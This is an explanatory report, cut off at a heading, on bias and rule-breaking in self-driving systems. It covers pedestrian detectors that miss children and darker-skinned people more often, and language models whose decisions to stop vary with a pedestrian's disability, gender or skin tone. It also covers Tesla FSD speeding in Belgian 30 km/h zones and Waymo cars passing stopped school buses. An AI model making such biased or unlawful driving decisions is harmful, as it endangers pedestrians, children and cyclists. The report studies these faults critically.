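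Miss rates were higher at night for every group. The gap between men and women also grew, from 0.1 percentage points by day to 3.4 at night, when six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. Some of the overall increase may come from differences between datasets, since two of the four contain only daytime images and one contains only night images. The percentages for children at night imply a sample of only 71, so the apparent growth in the gap between children and adults, from 22 to 25 points, could easily be due to chance.

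A camera takes many images a second, so missing a person in one image does not necessarily lead to a collision. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector with these average rates would miss an adult in five consecutive images 0.08 per cent of the time and a child 1.6 per cent of the time, about 20 times as often. In practice, a person the detector misses in one image is likely to be hard to see in the next, so both figures would be higher and the ratio probably smaller. Lidar or radar may also detect a person the camera misses.

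### Pose and mobility aids

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a much larger sample, 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, but examined posture instead of age or skin tone. A program worked out each person's pose from marked joints, which avoided labelling poses by hand. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, eight detectors missed 22.5 per cent of pedestrians on average. They missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side.

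These gaps kept the same direction when the researchers used only boxes more than 110 pixels tall, so pedestrians who appear small in the image do not explain them. Hiding part of the lower body, as parked cars often do, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for hiding part of the face or head.

Detection of wheelchair users is harder to test because the labels are missing. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) report in *PMMA* that the well-known driving datasets they reviewed, including Waymo's and nuScenes, do not label pedestrians who use mobility aids separately. A developer with only those labels cannot calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users, however many appear in the images.

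Liu and colleagues recorded more than 28,000 images of student volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park, using a camera on a pole 4 metres high. None of the volunteers normally used a mobility aid. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier set of over 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues collected 467 images to test whether a program can recognise the type of wheelchair, and found that accuracy fell under strong blur. None of these datasets shows how often a car on the road would miss a wheelchair user.

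### Rebalancing the training data

The usual remedy is to make the smaller group count for more in training. BDD100K's labelled training images show about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned people more weight in the loss. They trained a detector ten times at each weight. The table shows average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.75.

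| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Reweighting closed at most about a fifth of the gap, and the scores for darker-skinned people varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs. On a broader measure that averages over several overlap thresholds, the gap fell from 2.8 to 1.8 points. Scores for the lighter-skinned group also rose.

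Detection improved for both groups, perhaps because giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight also gives pedestrians as a whole more weight relative to the background. Training another version with extra weight on all pedestrians would show whether weighting by skin tone made a difference.

Changing the data can also narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared YOLOv12-S before and after further training on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in city streets. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the overall miss rate fell from 62 to 57 per cent, and the gap for people standing with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

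Developers can also generate images of people who are rare in the data. Some evidence on this comes from medical imaging, which has the same problem. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) claims that balanced synthetic scans can replace scarce real ones at a ratio of 100 to 1 without loss of accuracy or fairness. In *BenchX* (Chen, 2026), synthetic data helped a cancer detector in every age group, but unequally. The share of cancers it found rose from 41.7 to 60.4 per cent in the youngest group and from 69.8 to 95.1 per cent in the oldest, so the gap grew from 28 to 35 points. Synthetic pedestrians could also help some groups more than others, and they would have to look enough like real pedestrians for the benefit to carry over to the road.

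Training on equal numbers of examples from each group may not equalise miss rates, because some people are harder to detect however many examples the training set contains. Suppose that a group's miss rate is a + 2/√n, where n is its number of training examples and a is the part that more examples cannot remove. Let a be 4 per cent for adults and 15 per cent for children, who occupy fewer pixels. With 10,000 examples of adults and 300 of children, the detector misses 6 per cent of adults and 26.5 per cent of children. With 10,000 of each, it misses 17 per cent of children. The added examples close nearly half of the gap. Closing the rest requires another change, such as a sharper camera or a lower confidence threshold, though lowering the threshold would also produce more false alarms.

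The posture results are similar. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow. Facing away was the least common of the three orientations, but people facing away were the easiest to detect. These proportions come from the test images and may have been different in the training images.

Balancing one trait at a time can also leave combinations of traits unequal. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of boys and women but 30 per cent of girls and men, with equal numbers in each of the four groups. It misses 20 per cent of males, females, children and adults alike, so a test of age or gender alone would show no gap.

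The weighting experiment changed only the emphasis on skin tone, so it does not show the effect on combinations of traits, such as children with darker skin. The samples for testing combinations are also very small. Of the datasets Li and colleagues used, only BDD100K has skin-tone labels, and it has 190 labelled children. If darker skin is as common among these children as among the other labelled pedestrians, about 43 of them have darker skin. The night-time percentages imply that only 3 of the 190 children appear in night images.

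### Deciding whether to stop

A car that detects a pedestrian may still not yield. Human drivers treat pedestrians unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer to cross than white pedestrians. The paper reports tests of whether general-purpose language models and vision-language models, which some researchers use to make driving decisions, show similar biases.

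To test the language models, the researchers chose street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross and had a vision-language model describe each in up to five sentences. They removed any mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then added one detail about the pedestrian, such as an age, religion or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop. The rest of the text stayed the same, so a different answer must come from the added detail.

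Qwen-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, varied most. It stopped in 92 per cent of scenarios when the text gave no gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. It also stopped at low rates for some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age.

The other models stopped almost every time. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6 per cent of those with any other disability label. Mistral stopped for 98 per cent of women and 97 per cent of men. GPT-4o showed some statistically significant differences of about half a percentage point, such as those by religion, but that is only about 16 of the 3,157 scenarios.

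The result for paralysed pedestrians may partly reflect the wording. A model could take "paralysed" to mean that the person will not step into the road, even though the scenario describes an attempt to cross. That interpretation would not explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

Testing with photographs is harder, because it is hard to find two that differ only in who is crossing. Yoldas and colleagues therefore kept images that the vision-language model itself classified as showing a pedestrian who intended to cross and needed the car to stop to do so safely. They then prompted the model to act as a driving assistant and answer "Should the autonomous vehicle stop?", and separately prompted it to predict the pedestrian's traits.

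| Model | Trait guessed by the model | How often it chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Skin tone | Fair 7%, dark 0% |
| Qwen-3-VL | Gender | Female 35%, male 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Ethnicity | Indian 50%, most others below 4% |
| SPHINX | Ethnicity | Black 20%, white 10% |

The direction of the bias varies between models. Qwen-2.5-VL favoured people with lighter skin, as human drivers did in the American study, while SPHINX stopped more often for people it predicted to be Black.

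This test is weaker than the one with text. A model may guess "dark" when the pedestrian is in shadow or far away, and the shadow or distance may also affect its decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene can influence the result. The median stopping rates are also so low, from 1 to 30 per cent, that a car following these answers would endanger everyone.

The tested models answered questions about short texts or single images. None of them drives a vehicle, and none was trained on driving examples for the task. The results show biases that a driving model could inherit if it were built on one of these models, but they do not show how the finished driving model would behave.

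### Bias that comes with a pretrained model

A developer who builds a driving model on a vision-language model starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of text and images, then trains it further on recorded driving. Cleaning the recordings changes only the second stage of training.

Suppose a million clips include 2,000 in which a pedestrian is waiting to cross, and 10 of these pedestrians use wheelchairs. The driver fails to yield in 3 of those 10 clips. A perfect filter deletes the 3, so the model no longer learns from the recordings to drive past wheelchair users. But if the pretrained network already tends to drive past them, only 7 clips directly train it to stop.

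The clips of drivers yielding to other pedestrians might also correct the bias, if the model learns to stop for anyone at a crossing. With enough driving data, little of the original bias may remain. A developer could check this by running the same yielding test before and after training on driving data. Yoldas and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Outside driving, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models speculated more about the feelings or abilities of white disabled people and described Black disabled people more literally. Such differences could carry over to a driving system that turns images into text before deciding what to do. Yoldas and colleagues used a model to describe street scenes, and it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. They suggest removing such details before the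 decision, since the models tended to stop more often without them. This is simple when the decision relies on text, but a model that plans directly from camera images still has the person's appearance in its input.

Filtering could make the recordings less fair. To flag a clip in which the driver failed to yield, a program first has to detect the pedestrian. Suppose 100 such clips involve adults and 100 involve children, and the program misses people at the average daytime rates above. It would leave 19 of the clips with adults and 41 of those with children, so more than two-thirds of the remaining clips would involve children. Checking several images per clip would reduce both numbers, but any clip in which the program never detects the child would stay in the data as an example of good driving.

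## What developers say they remove, and how their vehicles behave

The evidence so far comes from research models, recordings and simulators. Several companies with cars on public roads have described some of their training data, and regulators, journalists and campaigners have recorded what those cars do. These accounts and records could show whether curation works in practice only if a known change in the data preceded a measured change in the driving. Companies rarely publish either, and they often change other parts of the software at the same time.

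### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does most of the driving while a person watches the road and remains legally responsible. Engineers programmed early versions to sometimes roll through stop signs. In early 2022 Tesla filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, over a function that let a car cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). The function worked only where speed limits were low, visibility was good and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla switched it off with a software update for almost 54,000 cars and said it knew of no resulting crashes.

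This fault came from an explicit rule that engineers had written, so it was easy to find and switch off. Cleaner recordings would not have removed it, because the cars had not learned it from drivers.

Tesla later trained a network to plan paths by imitating how its customers drove. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* reports that the project had analysed about 10 million video clips by early 2023. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that the network would do better than an average driver because Tesla used only clips in which people had handled the situation well. Reviewers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

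A five-star driver is smooth and doesn't waste the passenger's time, so a reviewer could give the top rating to someone who rolls gently through an empty junction without stopping. Tesla also reportedly had to search for clips of drivers who stopped fully, because so few do.

That search may have mattered more than the grading. In the earlier example with 950 rolled stops and 50 full ones, deleting 90 per cent of the rolls still leaves them in the majority. Adding 5,000 full stops from other recordings would then cut the share of rolls to under 2 per cent. If one driver in 20 stops fully, a program would have to search about 100,000 approaches to find those 5,000, which is feasible for a company with millions of cars. But Isaacson gives no count of FSD's rolled stops before and after, so his account doesn't show what effect the method had.

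Crashes at stop signs don't fill this gap. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged drove through a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. The crash record doesn't make clear whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Autopilot's basic functions keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead but don't stop it at stop signs, so a crash on Autopilot wouldn't be evidence of what FSD had learned. Even if FSD was on, failing to notice a stop sign is a different fault from rolling through it slowly as human drivers do, and filtering rolled stops out of the training data would address only the rolling.

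### The US investigation of FSD

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, including driving through red lights. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency acted on complaints, media reports and the crash reports that manufacturers have to file.

The news site Electrek reports 58 incidents. A later count, in *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* from the smaller motoring site 32cars.ru, includes 62 owner complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media. Neither count gives a failure rate, because both leave out how far the cars drove on FSD and how often drivers intervened without reporting it.

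NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information on 3 December. It planned to assess whether FSD detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. As with undetected pedestrians, changing the training demonstrations would help less with detection than with the response.

In March 2026 Electrek reported that this investigation was still open, along with two others. One concerns how Tesla reports crashes. The other covers crashes in poor visibility, and NHTSA had just moved it to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis. That investigation began with four crashes and had grown to nine incidents, with six more under examination.

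### Speed limits in Brussels

Testing one car on chosen streets avoids some of the problems with complaints, because the testers also record when nothing goes wrong. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises such a test by a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. The drives took place between 20 and 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. The group published its report on 24 September.

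*Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, from the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, describes a test drive of about 400 kilometres in a new Model 3 on dry roads. The testers used FSD's standard mode, switched off the Contextual Max Speed setting and set the permitted excess over the speed limit to zero, so they had not told the car to speed.

| Kind of street | Speed limit | Places tested | Places where the car exceeded the limit | Average top speed at those places | Places where the screen showed a wrong limit |
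|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones | 30 km/h | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | about 90% |
| Residential zones | 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | about 26 km/h | about two-thirds |
| Cycle streets | 30 km/h | 6 | not given | not given | all |

Johanna.be's summary calls 44 km/h the average speed on the 16 stretches, but Auto.cz says it is the average of the highest speeds reached. The car may therefore have driven more slowly for much of the time. The summary also cites the World Health Organization for the claim that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. That comparison applies to a collision at the car's top speed.

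The 55 per cent figure also depends on how the testers counted. They made 59 passes over the 29 stretches, or about two per stretch. If one fast pass was enough for a stretch to count, and passes were independent, a car that sped on a third of its passes would exceed the limit on 55 per cent of stretches. But the same sign is likely to cause the same error twice, so the share of fast passes was probably between a third and 55 per cent.

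The speeding looks more like a fault in working out which limit applies than a habit copied from drivers. In many cases the car read the 30 km/h sign correctly and briefly displayed it, then showed 50 km/h as the limit in force and chose its speed accordingly. Its top speed of 44 km/h would be normal in a 50 km/h zone. If the cause is such a fault, deleting every speeding driver from the training data might not stop the speeding.

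Imitation could still be part of the cause, since people also drive at 44 km/h in 30 zones. The best check would be how fast the car drove where the screen showed the correct limit, but that was only about three of the 29 stretches. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that a Citroën C3, which the testers also drove, identified all seven speed limits in a comparison in which the Tesla got six wrong. An ordinary car's equipment could evidently read the signs.

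Belgian law bans cars from overtaking cyclists on cycle streets, but FSD tried to do so several times. On one drive it made four attempts to pass the same cyclist, and the supervising driver stopped all four. Jalopnik notes that there are few places in the United States where a driver can't legally pass a cyclist. A clip of an American driver overtaking a bicycle with plenty of room is therefore a good demonstration for driving in the United States, and a filter based on American law would keep it, even though the same manoeuvre is illegal on a Belgian cycle street.

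Tesla has not made public whether its training data contain Belgian cycle streets, or in what proportion. The explanation is therefore only a guess, though it fits the rest of the test. Johanna.be found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. It seems to have learned how to behave near cyclists in general, but not the rule for cycle streets.

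RDW, the Dutch authority that approved FSD Supervised in April 2026, explains its decision in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It analysed data from cars driven in Europe and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Its programme was much larger than Johanna.be's, but the number of runs does not show how the car behaves in 30 km/h zones.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a fault. *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Tesla study released in September, which found that FSD doesn't speed excessively and matches the speed of surrounding traffic. By that standard, a recording of someone doing 44 in a 30 zone along with everyone else shows good driving, and a filter would keep it. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that FSD is a learning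 system that adapts over time. But unless Tesla treats mild speeding as a fault, more learning from drivers could preserve the speeding.

Tesla has since promised that its cars will not exceed the limit by more than 10 per cent, according to the Swedish article *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* in Dagens PS. This sounds like a programmed cap rather than a change in the training data. In a 30 km/h zone, it would hold the car to 33 km/h if the car uses the correct limit. If the car uses 50 km/h as the limit, the cap would be 55 km/h, and the car could still average 44 km/h on every one of the 16 stretches.

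Speed limits that apply only at certain times cause similar trouble. An account of 100 days with FSD, published by the University of Queensland (2026), reports that the car had difficulties with school zones and weaved from side to side almost every time it crossed one small bridge. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition on 9 October alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. The agency lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. It has not yet decided whether to investigate.

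### Waymo and school buses

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and its researchers have published more than most about choosing training data. Bronstein and colleagues favoured difficult segments, and Xu and colleagues searched millions of miles of driving for rare situations. But these are research projects, and they don't show which recordings Waymo uses to train the software in its robotaxis.

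The clearest example of a rare, dangerous fault in these cars is failing to stop for school buses. In the United States, drivers usually have to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. Five came after a software update meant to fix the problem.

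Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The school district helped the company collect data by letting it record school buses with their lights and stop arms operating. The district reported further violations in January 2026.

This case is closer than any of the Tesla cases to a field test of curation, because the fault had been identified, the bus cameras could record it, and the developer gathered examples of exactly that situation. The fault did not disappear promptly, which is some evidence that a rare behaviour can persist despite a targeted attempt to remove it.

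It is weaker evidence about the data, because the new recordings may not have been part of the cars' training by January. If they were, a bus parked for filming may have looked too different from one that stops in traffic and extends its stop arm when the car is already alongside. The December recall may also have changed rules in the planner instead of anything learned from recordings. And the cars may have improved a good deal without becoming perfect, which a count of violations alone can't show. Ten illegal passes would be a failure rate of 1 per cent if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.1 per cent if they had met 10,000.

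### "Confidently assertive" driving

Waymo has also deliberately changed how its cars behave in ordinary traffic. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars in San Francisco that used to wait for everyone else and now change lanes in tunnels and pull away quickly. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt busy traffic.

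Bindley saw a Waymo pull out at a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, then change lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped another Waymo for making a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. One resident repeated a friend's story of a Waymo slowing at a junction without stopping fully. The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand, and Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

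Ludwick said Waymo wanted a change in how its cars drive and made it through software updates. He didn't say whether the updates changed the demonstrations, the rewards used in training or the hand-written rules, so his explanation doesn't show that the cars picked up these habits from human drivers. He would not discuss particular incidents. The illegal U-turn could have come from the demonstrations, the rewards or the rules, or from a failure to detect the sign.

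Ludwick's example of a good decision shows why a filter for illegal driving might not suit the company. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't block traffic. When a delivery truck stops in the lane, people drive around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Deleting every clip of a car crossing a double line would leave the car stuck behind the truck, while keeping them all would include drivers who crossed out of impatience. To tell these crossings apart, a program would need to know whether the truck was parked or waiting at a light, and whether the driver could see far enough ahead.

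So "undesirable" has no fixed meaning, even within one company. Waymo might once have treated a hesitant start at a junction as a good example to learn from and now treat it as a fault. If Waymo does curate for assertiveness, it has to change its filters whenever its idea of good driving changes.

### Li Auto, NVIDIA and Mobileye

Li Auto, a Chinese car maker, has described selecting training data by driver instead of by clip, using recordings from owners whose driving it rates as highly skilled. This requires little reviewing, because one rating covers thousands of hours. It should remove much of the jerky or careless driving, but it can't remove a habit that skilled drivers share. If 95 per cent of all owners roll through stop signs and 90 per cent of the skilled ones do too, selecting the skilled owners barely changes what the model learns about stop signs. Skilled drivers probably also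 get into trouble less often, so their recordings may contain fewer recoveries from mistakes.

NVIDIA says in its Halos brief that its workflows filter out undesirable behaviours and biases. According to KE:SAI, the company probably selected Alpamayo 1's 80,000 hours of training data from more than a million hours. If so, NVIDIA kept at most 8 per cent, but as with the Cosmos filters, that proportion doesn't show whether anyone checked for bad driving. NVIDIA has released the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but not the data or the training recipe, so outsiders can test how Alpamayo 1 drives but can't train a second version on the unselected recordings for comparison.

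Mobileye's Meteor, described earlier, instead begins with the driving system's failures. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) adds that the tool works on recordings from different countries, road types and weather, and that more than 8 million vehicles upload data to Mobileye every day.

In the post's example of a weakness that Meteor might identify, the system gives too little importance to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. A second tool, Genario, then generates artificial video with variations in the obstacle's shape, size and position, and in the light and weather. This could help with a fault like the weaving on the Queensland bridge, which happened on almost every crossing and so would be easy to reproduce.

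Mobileye says Meteor does not target "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions so unusual that nobody can realistically train for them. In those cases, the car has to rely on what it learned elsewhere or on its other safeguards. Mobileye gives no failure rates in this post or the earlier one on Meteor.

### What crash totals leave out

Some of these systems have good overall crash figures. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver in five cities and had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. The figure is the company's own, but it covers a lot of driving, and no one was at the wheel to prevent the cars' mistakes.

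A car with such a record can still pass school buses illegally, because the total includes violations like those in Austin only when someone is badly hurt. The total also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk, which at a school bus is nearly always a child. The 91 per cent figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they stop for school buses.

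Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Auto.cz reports the company's claim that, over more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries, cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than Teslas driven manually. The fleet-wide studies on Tesla's *Article 39* page, which presents its safety data for European approval, separate motorways from city streets and other roads. Tesla acknowledges on the page that the studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

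Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so these omissions could matter a great deal. Suppose that on city streets, both FSD and manual driving have 1 collision per million kilometres in light traffic and 5 in heavy traffic. If 90 per cent of FSD kilometres are in light traffic, its overall rate is 1.4. If only 40 per cent of manual kilometres are in light traffic, the manual rate is 3.4. FSD would then appear 2.4 times as safe as manual driving, even though the two are equally safe in the same traffic. Tesla's ratio is larger, and some of the difference in safety may be real, but readers can't tell how much from the published comparison.

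In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation and calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. The office also criticises gaps in the agency's own data.

Supervising drivers also keep faults out of crash data. When FSD tried four times to pass the Belgian cyclist, the driver intervened each time, so there was no crash to record. In a crash database, a system that attempts a dangerous manoeuvre every day under an alert driver looks the same as one that never attempts it. Complaints, by contrast, overrepresent faults, because people seldom write to a regulator about a car that stopped at a red light. Measuring how often a fault occurs requires a record of every encounter in which it could have happened, including the uneventful ones.

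### Data, rules and rewards in one car

Even a complete record of encounters would show how the whole car behaves, and the training data shape only part of that behaviour. Suppose a model plans to roll through 30 per cent of stop signs, and a hand-written rule catches 95 per cent of those rolls and stops the car. The car then rolls through 1.5 per cent of signs. If better data reduce the model's own rate to 10 per cent, the car's rate falls to 0.5 per cent. The company could get the same result by leaving the model alone and improving the rule so that it catches just over 98 per cent of rolls, and an observer at the junction could not tell which change it had made.

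Reinforcement learning can also change how a model drives, through new rewards or penalties, without any change in the recordings. A fault that looks human does not necessarily come from recordings of human driving. Tesla's rolling stop of 2022 came from a rule, and Waymo's assertiveness came from a decision about how its cars should behave.

The companies can separate these causes because they can run the learned model in simulation with the rules switched off and compare versions trained on different data. Outsiders often lack basic facts about crashes. Under an NHTSA order, manufacturers must report crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, Tesla blacks out parts of its reports, including the description of the crash, the software version and whether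 the road was within the system's approved operating area.

In the two crashes, both in October 2025, a Tesla had stopped on a busy motorway before another vehicle hit it. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there, which would be a fault, or stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. Researchers can't tell which because the description is blacked out. Without the software version, they also can't match either crash to a change in the training data.

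## How much testing would show that a rare behaviour is gone

A developer who has removed a dangerous behaviour from the training data still has to show that the car no longer does it. If the behaviour was rare, a few months without an incident prove little, because the car may hardly ever have been in a situation that triggers it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails with probability p each time it meets a certain situation, and each encounter is independent of the others. It gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean encounters, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left satisfies

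(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a car makes no errors in n independent encounters, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/n. To show that a car wrongly passes fewer than 1 per cent of the stopped school buses it meets, a developer therefore needs about 300 encounters without an error. If the car meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, the test takes about 3 million miles.

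One per cent is a lenient limit. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would meet 200 stopped buses and could pass two of them illegally. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would require 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass, or 300 million miles of driving.

A car that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that wrongly passes 0.5 per cent of buses, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 encounters without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs about 470 encounters.

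The encounters also have to resemble those the car will have in use. Driving past the same parked bus 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, because the car will probably do the same thing each time. Similarly, Topan and colleagues point out that a dataset with too many motorway miles can't support a claim about city junctions.

Showing that a filter caused an improvement takes even more testing. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data passes 1 per cent of buses and a filtered version passes 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 3,700 encounters for each model, or 37 million miles each. This is a strong reason to make the comparison in simulation.

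### What an update does to earlier evidence

The 3 million clean miles are evidence only about the version of the software that drove them. Retraining can change the whole network, so a developer can't assume that only the intended behaviour has changed. In *PAD*'s removal test, for example, some retrained planners scored higher on average but far worse in hundreds of scenes.

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles a month and receives a new model every month. Each version meets about 100 stopped school buses, so even a perfect record supports only an upper limit of 3 per cent on that version's failure rate, however many years the fleet has been driving. To combine results from different months, the developer has to assume that no update made the car worse at handling school buses. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list describes "invariance of everything"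 as the best possible case, in which all the evidence collected is relevant.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe model will succeed by chance. A model that wrongly passes exactly 1 per cent of buses has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 encounters without an error. If a developer retrains after each failed test, and none of 14 successive versions is any better, the chance that at least one completes the test without an error is just over half.

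The same contributor argues that test mileage should be added to what a developer could already claim before testing, since nobody would build such a car without other precautions. Suppose earlier work makes the developer 90 per cent sure that the car passes 0.1 per cent of buses, with a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 5 per cent. If the car then encounters 50 buses and passes none of them, the probability that the true figure is 5 per cent falls to about 0.9 per cent. This result depends heavily on the initial 90 per cent and on the assumption that only these two figures are possible. Curation could contribute to the initial confidence, but only if experiments had shown that filtering a fault out of the data reliably removes it from the driving.

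### Miles and hours

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, was published in 2016 by the American research organisation RAND. It calculates how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to support three claims, each with 95 per cent confidence, using the American rates for 2013 as the human benchmark.

| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
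|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, and detecting a death rate 5 per cent below the human one would take 215 billion miles.

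Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for the 20 per cent improvement, but a test of that length would detect the improvement only half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. It is also only a limited problem for the larger figures, because the assumed death rate would mean about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles and 99 in 11 billion, enough for the approximation to work fairly well.

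Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo claimed 100 million miles in 2025, which is more than a third of the 275 million and enough to compare crash and injury rates. But those miles include years of carrying passengers, while the RAND estimates are about what a company could show before release. The estimates also assume that the human rate is known exactly. A realistic test would need to be longer, because that rate changes from year to year and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

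In NVIDIA's Halos Safety Evaluation Framework, Topan and colleagues illustrate the scale of the task with a target of no more than one death in every 10 million to 100 million hours. They derive it from a human rate of one death every 1 million to 10 million hours and a rough safety factor of ten, but note that the right target is open to debate. The RAND benchmark of one death per 92 million miles falls within their human range, since at 25 miles per hour it equals one death every 3.7 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that cars meet the stricter target would require 30 million to 300 million hours without a death, which would take the same hundred cars between 34 and 340 years.

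Narrower claims need less driving. In one of the framework's examples, a supervised system turning across traffic may have at most one serious conflict that drivers could not generally control per 20,000 hours. Showing this takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Engineers can pick out the junctions from those hours and simulate only these, since the failure can't occur in the rest of the driving. But if the program that picks them out misses the most confusing junctions, the measured failure rate will be too low. Topan and colleagues therefore want the safety argument to include the error rates of such tools.

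Recordings also help when the model is updated, because a developer can run each new version through the same 60,000 hours in simulation. But if engineers keep correcting the model until it passes the junctions in those recordings, passing them no longer shows how it would handle other junctions.

### Making rare cases common

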